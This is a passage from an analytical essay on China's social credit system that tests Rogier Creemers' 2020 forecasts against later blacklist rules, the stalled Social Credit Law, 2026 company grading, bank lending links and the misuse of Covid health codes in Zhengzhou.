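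He also had a theory about why the frightening version was so popular. In his 2018 Asia Society interview he said that some of the fears were warranted, but that much Western writing on social credit was "about us", meaning people's doubts about technology and their own political systems. A year later he told Jung that the publicity had been part of a loose movement to talk about the scary things China does, which helped build support for tougher policies. Pence's speech, which defended tariffs on Chinese goods, fits that description. But Creemers offered no evidence of other writers' motives, and their claims could be true even if they were politically useful.

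### What the legal scholars disputed

Chen, Lin and Liu correct the same myths as Creemers and draw on his paper, but they consider the existing system dangerous. They call it the "rule of trust", meaning government through vague and expanding rules about trustworthiness, and argue that it undermines the rule of law. People cannot know in advance what will count as untrustworthy when the label covers lawful acts, as in Henan. The penalties also fall hardest on people who are already poor, since a debtor who loses access to jobs and professional licences has less chance of recovering. They also found no effective way to make an agency correct a mistaken listing.

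Cheung and Chen focus on how joint punishment works. Computers match people against the shared blacklists, and the other agencies then impose penalties without investigating the facts or judging how serious the offence was. This process, which Cheung and Chen call "semi-automated", helps to explain why very different offences lead to the same penalty. The ban on high-speed trains covers people who ignored a court judgment, managers of hospitals or pharmacies that broke social security agreements, and passengers who smoked in a carriage. A person who lies about being related to their spouse when registering a marriage cannot obtain a trusted-trader certificate from customs.

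Creemers does not dispute that the penalties are disproportionate by design. In the Asia Society interview, he said that a football hooligan in Europe may be barred from the stadium but can still board a plane. Chinese officials, he said, had found proportionate penalties ineffective and were "trying to turn up the heat". He added that many Chinese academics and lawyers he had spoken to were wary of this. Creemers explains the policy more than he criticises it, whereas his critics regard the disproportion as a basic legal defect.

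The apparent disagreement about automation is also small. Creemers was describing how a person gets onto a blacklist, which takes a human decision. Cheung and Chen were describing what happens afterwards, when other agencies act on the listing with little thought. Both accounts can be right, and the second stage may matter more to the person on the list.

Creemers disagrees with Cheung and Chen about whether social credit enforces the law or partly replaces it. He maintained in 2020 that it only adds to the consequences of existing offences. Cheung and Chen reply, in effect, that these added consequences are the problem, because agencies with no authority over an offence punish people for being "untrustworthy" and so avoid the legal limits on punishment. This strong objection applies even to the national blacklists, where Creemers' description is most accurate. Late in 2020 the State Council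 told agencies to respect proportionality, but Cheung and Chen doubted that this would help while the same mechanism stayed in place.

They also differ about the future. Cheung and Chen define a "data state" as one that uses data to monitor, evaluate and control its subjects so fully that they have little room to defend their autonomy. They argue that China could become one if it fully joined up social credit's financial, regulatory and moral functions and connected them to its other data projects. Some cities had already linked credit records to "grid management", in which officials divide neighbourhoods into small units and monitor the residents of each. Creemers put more emphasis on the obstacles, and told Asia Society that the Chinese government had "a great track record of screwing up complex IT projects". But in 2020 he called fears of a merger with surveillance "legitimate", citing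 cameras that caught jaywalkers and the health apps of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Who took up the correction

Creemers was one of several people who corrected the story, and not the first. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, had criticised foreign coverage in December 2017, and did so again in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018). MERICS, a German research institute on China, published Creemers' interview. In July 2019 the radio programme The World and *Wired* magazine ran a joint report in which Emmanouilidou and Matsakis (2019) called much of the Western media narrative "outright false".

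The correction spread slowly. Power gave her lecture about six months after that broadcast. In March 2021 Creemers argued in the Swiss magazine *Schweizer Monat* that social credit was not the most dangerous of China's technology projects. When his own university announced the article in *Rogier Creemers in Schweizer Monat about China's social credit system* (2021), it told readers that someone caught jaywalking in China "will get a low social credit score".

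A month later the European Commission proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 extended the ban to private companies. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. The banned practice closely resembles the system Power described, so the dystopian portrayal may well have influenced the ban, but the Act does not mention China and the resemblance alone does not prove a connection. Chinese blacklists do impose penalties in unrelated areas, but if Creemers is right that they involve no AI, a European version would probably fall outside the ban.

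## His forecasts of 2020 and what has happened since

The period of the 2014 plan ended in 2020, and Creemers set out what he expected next in the last chapter of his Gavekal report that December. He returned to the subject three months later in the *Schweizer Monat* essay, whose English version is *How Orwellian Is Chinas Social Credit System?* Between them, the two texts contain six main forecasts:

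- the government would publish a draft Social Credit Law by early 2021;
- agencies would blacklist people and firms only for serious offences, and would make it easier to get off a list;
- Beijing would rein in local schemes and centralise the system;
- private companies' data would stay out of it;
- financial credit rating would remain fairly separate;
- there was little risk of the system becoming an AI-driven engine of repression, because the Party would not hand decisions to algorithms.

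Creemers wrote that centralisation, together with the surveillance that grew during the Covid-19 pandemic, would increase the state's capacity for "pervasive and intrusive social control".

### The draft rules of July 2020

Creemers drew several of these forecasts from a document that the NDRC published in July 2020. The document allowed blacklisting only for acts that broke a law or regulation and fell into one of four groups. The State Council had listed nearly the same groups of serious cases in 2016.

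The procedures were a bigger change. Agencies would have to notify people before blacklisting them. Only governments at county level or above could blacklist anyone, and provincial authorities could review their decisions. Local governments could record only the types of information listed in the national catalogue, and any local or industry scheme that still broke the rules at the end of 2021 would become invalid.

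Creemers described these rules as if they were already in force, but the NDRC had issued them as a draft for public comment. The State Council's guidance of December 2020 gave local governments more discretion. According to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, the guidance reiterated that they could write their own supplementary rules. Creemers acknowledged in *Schweizer Monat* that they could also add their own catalogues of information.

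### The law is years late

Creemers's forecast about the law was his least accurate. In the main text of his 2020 report he expected a public draft by early 2021, and a margin note said the government would probably pass the law by then. In *Schweizer Monat* he was more cautious and expected it "within the next years".

He had some reason for optimism. According to 9DASHLINE's *What’s new about China’s new (draft) social credit law?*, the legislature put research on such a law into its plan in 2018, and officials had a first draft for internal review in 2020. But the public did not see a draft until 14 November 2022, according to the European Chamber's *Call for Comments on Social Credit System Construction Law* (2022). That was more than a year and a half later than Creemers had expected.

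The bill then lost priority. In September 2023 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, published its plan for the five years to 2028. The plan puts the social credit law in the second of three categories, for bills that will go forward only "when the conditions become ripe", as translated by NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature. Several other bills in that category have since moved ahead of it, with lawmakers passing one on ethnic unity and beginning to review others on childcare and health insurance.

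The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its plan for 2026, lists 34 bills for review and many preparatory projects. The social credit law is in neither group, although the preparatory projects include a law on rewarding Good Samaritans, which is listed next to it in the five-year plan. The Standing Committee can take up bills outside its annual plan, but People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026) does not include the social credit law among the bills for the August session. Chinese bills usually need two or three readings over several months, so the social credit law almost certainly had not passed by December 2026.

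Creemers expected the law to set the system's limits, but most of them are in policy documents, which officials can rewrite without going to the legislature.

### Stricter rules, but more blacklists

Creemers was right about the procedures for blacklists. In March 2025, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the most important later document, a set of opinions titled *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025). It requires every blacklist and penalty to be based on a law, a regulation or a central policy document, though a policy document is not enough for any measure that takes away rights or adds duties. Each ministry must also publish the conditions for being put on and removed from its list.

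The legal test in the 2025 opinions is looser than the one Creemers described in *Schweizer Monat*, under which only central laws, regulations and policies would count. Regulations passed by local legislatures now also count.

Creemers also wrote that the government was cracking down on new blacklists, but it has since added some. The same opinions call for lists in four more fields: property, the internet, the job market, and medium- and long-term energy contracts. Those on a list of serious offenders can lose access to government funds, tax breaks, public contracts, share and bond issues, and civil service jobs.

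The rules for finance show both tendencies. The National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, brought them into force on 1 October 2026. Ni (2026), in *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*, gives three grounds for listing:

- obtaining a loan by fraud;
- obtaining an official licence by deception, bribery or other improper means;
- having a business licence revoked as a penalty.

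The regulator must send a notice before listing a person or firm and let them respond. After a year on the list, those who meet three conditions can apply to leave early. Creemers expected these safeguards, and the grounds for listing are serious. But the list is new, and one economist whom Ni quotes praised it for ensuring that those who break trust in one place face restrictions everywhere. Another expected it to place a lifelong constraint on people who work in finance, which is hard to reconcile with early removal.

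Firms now have a clearer way to repair their credit. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (March 2026) describes the process. Once a record has been public for a minimum period, the firm can apply through the Credit China website, which forwards the request to the agency that made the original finding. If that agency approves, it updates the record and grades the firm again. Private credit agencies must update their files too, and may not charge the firm for corrections. China News Service's *上半年北京28.5万户经营主体完成信用修复* reports that 285,000 businesses in Beijing completed credit repair in the first half of 2026.

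After credit repair, officials change the record's status from unrepaired to repaired but keep the history, according to Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026). Under the 2025 opinions, they must also stop publishing the record and lift the penalties. The public should therefore no longer see the offence, though officials with access to the full file presumably still can.

### Debtors on the court blacklist

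Most people on a blacklist are there because of a debt. MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies in 28 model cities the NDRC had chosen, or about 0.5% of the cities' combined population. Between 70% and 90% of the listings were for failing to comply with a court judgment. The Financial Times reported in December 2023 that courts had 8.54 million people on their blacklist, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. It added that they could not pay through Alipay or WeChat, a serious handicap in a country where many people rarely use cash. The number has since fallen, according to the court official China Daily quoted in 2025.

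MERICS found a company that had failed to pay a fine of about 600 yuan, less than $100, on the same list as firms that had defaulted on loans of a billion yuan. It also cites a China Youth Daily survey in which 83.9% of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it, though the survey does not show how often this happens.

The authorities were lenient during the pandemic, giving debtors a grace period before blacklisting them and making allowances for companies that paid wages late. In the 2025 opinions, the Party and government told courts to follow the listing procedures strictly and to "optimise" the penalties, without saying which ones should change. The forecast that blacklists would become easier to leave has so far come true more clearly for firms than for these debtors, who must still pay or persuade a court to take them off the list.

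### Local schemes and national grades

Scores for individuals have become less important, as Creemers expected. MERICS found that by 2021 the central authorities had banned punishments for low scores, and the city schemes it studied were voluntary and worked like airline loyalty programmes. Only about 15% of people in Hangzhou had activated an account, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu. Weihai left jaywalking and red-light offences out of its scores, and Suzhou never carried out a plan to lower the scores of video gamers.

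The 2025 opinions still let local governments rate individuals, but only to guide rewards, and forbid them to use private information or anything unrelated to credit. At least one city, the "Meritown" of the Stanford paper, has gone further and punished residents.

Centralisation has gone much more slowly. MERICS subtitled its 2021 study "From fragmentation towards integration", but most of its evidence showed fragmentation. Forty-seven institutions were involved in the system, and they had issued thousands of documents without agreeing on a definition of "credit". Only 10% to 25% of the records for various industry blacklists effectively reached the central databases. Some of the model cities uploaded their data as spreadsheets, news items or even images.

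Local rules could also be very vague. Ningbo's environmental department could blacklist a firm for any violation it "believes" belongs on the list. In Anqing, officials blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school to protest compulsory teaching in Mandarin. These cases show why Beijing wanted limits, but most date from 2020, before the new limits took effect, so they are not evidence of whether the limits work.

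In a plan of March 2026, the State Council ordered ministries to find and clean up local company ratings that did not follow national rules by the end of the year. The NDRC's draft of July 2020 had set a similar deadline of the end of 2021. Local governments had evidently gone on running unauthorised ratings for years after Creemers expected them to stop.

The 2026 plan does centralise the grading of firms. The NDRC gives each firm an overall grade, and ministries add grades for their own industries. Grades generally run from A to D, and agencies must reassess firms at least once a year. Regulators are to vary their inspections according to a firm's industry grade and consider that grade when awarding subsidies. A firm with a D from the NDRC cannot get an A from a ministry, whereas in 2020 Creemers found that industry and local ratings took precedence over the general one. He was therefore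 right about the move towards centralisation, at least for companies, but it took more than five years.

### Private data and bank lending

Creemers expected social credit to keep relying on government records, and for individuals it largely has. MERICS reported that officials had excluded the big technology companies because they feared side effects and a public backlash. Plans for early local trials included behavioural data from outside the government, but officials later dropped it.

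The boundary is weakening for businesses. In their 2025 opinions, the Party and government called for integrating public and market credit information and sharing more data on contracts, supply chains and transactions. The 2026 plan still bases government grades mainly on government records, but it also allows other information that departments "acquire" in the course of their duties. That could include some commercial data, depending on how officials interpret the wording.

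So far, more of the planned exchange goes from the state to private companies. The State Council encourages online platforms to send more customers to trustworthy firms and to agree on joint restrictions for untrustworthy ones. Creemers had written in *Schweizer Monat* that blacklists "were and are state-run only". He was discussing consumers, whom the new measure does not cover, but several private platforms could now shut out the same seller at once.

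His forecast about financial credit has held up less well. In November 2020, regulators proposed that Ant and other online lenders share their data with the PBOC's credit centre or with Baihang, the joint rating company. Creemers thought that such data could in theory reach the social credit database, but that the two systems would stay separate because their purposes differed. The draft law of 2022 supported him, since it had separate rules for each system, according to Pearls and Irritations' *China just announced a new social credit law. Here’s what it means* (2022). But Liaoning province was considering how to reward blood donors in the financial credit system, according to the same article. Emerald's *New law will consolidate China's social credit system* (2022) predicted more attempts to link the two.

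The government is now deliberately linking social credit to bank lending for companies. A state platform gives banks credit information about small firms, and gov.cn (2025) reports that banks had lent 37.3 trillion yuan (about $5.2 trillion) through it by February 2025. The 2026 plan encourages banks to use government grades when deciding whether to lend and how much interest to charge, and aims for a "unified comprehensive evaluation system" for firms. A factory's safety or tax record could therefore affect its interest rate. This may help honest small businesses that have no collateral, which was one of the original purposes of social credit. The connection is much closer than Creemers predicted, although he was right that the two have different purposes. Nothing similar has happened to individuals on a national scale.

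### Algorithms and the health codes

Creemers doubted that social credit would become an automated system of repression, partly because the Party wanted to keep decisions in its officials' hands. He also said the Party needed to leave room for individual initiative, because economic growth depended on it. In *Schweizer Monat* he added that the authorities feared self-learning algorithms might become uncontrollable.

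The record of social credit itself supports him. MERICS found that the system relied heavily on human investigations and decisions, and that officials often used little more than Excel and WeChat. A January 2021 revision of the Administrative Penalties Law was meant to ensure that people check evidence that machines collect. The 2026 company grades could involve more automatic calculation, since agencies will combine many indicators into one result, but the State Council's plan does not provide for AI to decide on penalties.

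The Covid health codes are harder to reconcile with his argument. Ant and Tencent began developing them in February 2020 on the State Council's instructions, and by December more than 100 cities used them. Users entered their symptoms, temperature and travel history in a phone app, which combined the answers with government data to assign them a colour. People with a green code could move freely, while a yellow code meant seven days of quarantine and a red code meant 14. Guards and shopkeepers checked the codes at housing compounds, stations and businesses. Users complained that nobody explained how the app assigned colours and that they could not appeal. The New York Times found that Alipay's version sent a user's location and identifying code to an outside server, through a function whose name referred to the police.

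Creemers described all this in the same report as his forecast. He noted that the codes had no link to the formal social credit system, so a red code did not lower anyone's standing there. But he recognised that they had two features social credit lacked, real-time location tracking and algorithmic decisions, and that they showed how social credit and surveillance might one day converge. He did not explain how this fitted with his claim about the Party. Within weeks of an emergency, the government had let software decide whether millions of people could leave home, using data from private companies, which he expected social credit to exclude.

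He could reply that the codes were an emergency measure and that officials had set the rules. An episode in Henan province in 2022 lends some support to this, but it also shows that officials could misuse the codes. Several rural banks there had frozen their customers' savings, and in June depositors who travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest found that their codes had turned red. Some who had not travelled also received red codes. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors without any public health reason, and punished five of those responsible.

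The officials in Zhengzhou overrode the software, so they had kept control of it, as Creemers predicted. He had seen that control as a reason to think such a system was unlikely to lead to repression. But there it made the abuse possible, because a few officials could use an automated system to confine more than a thousand people who had broken no rule.
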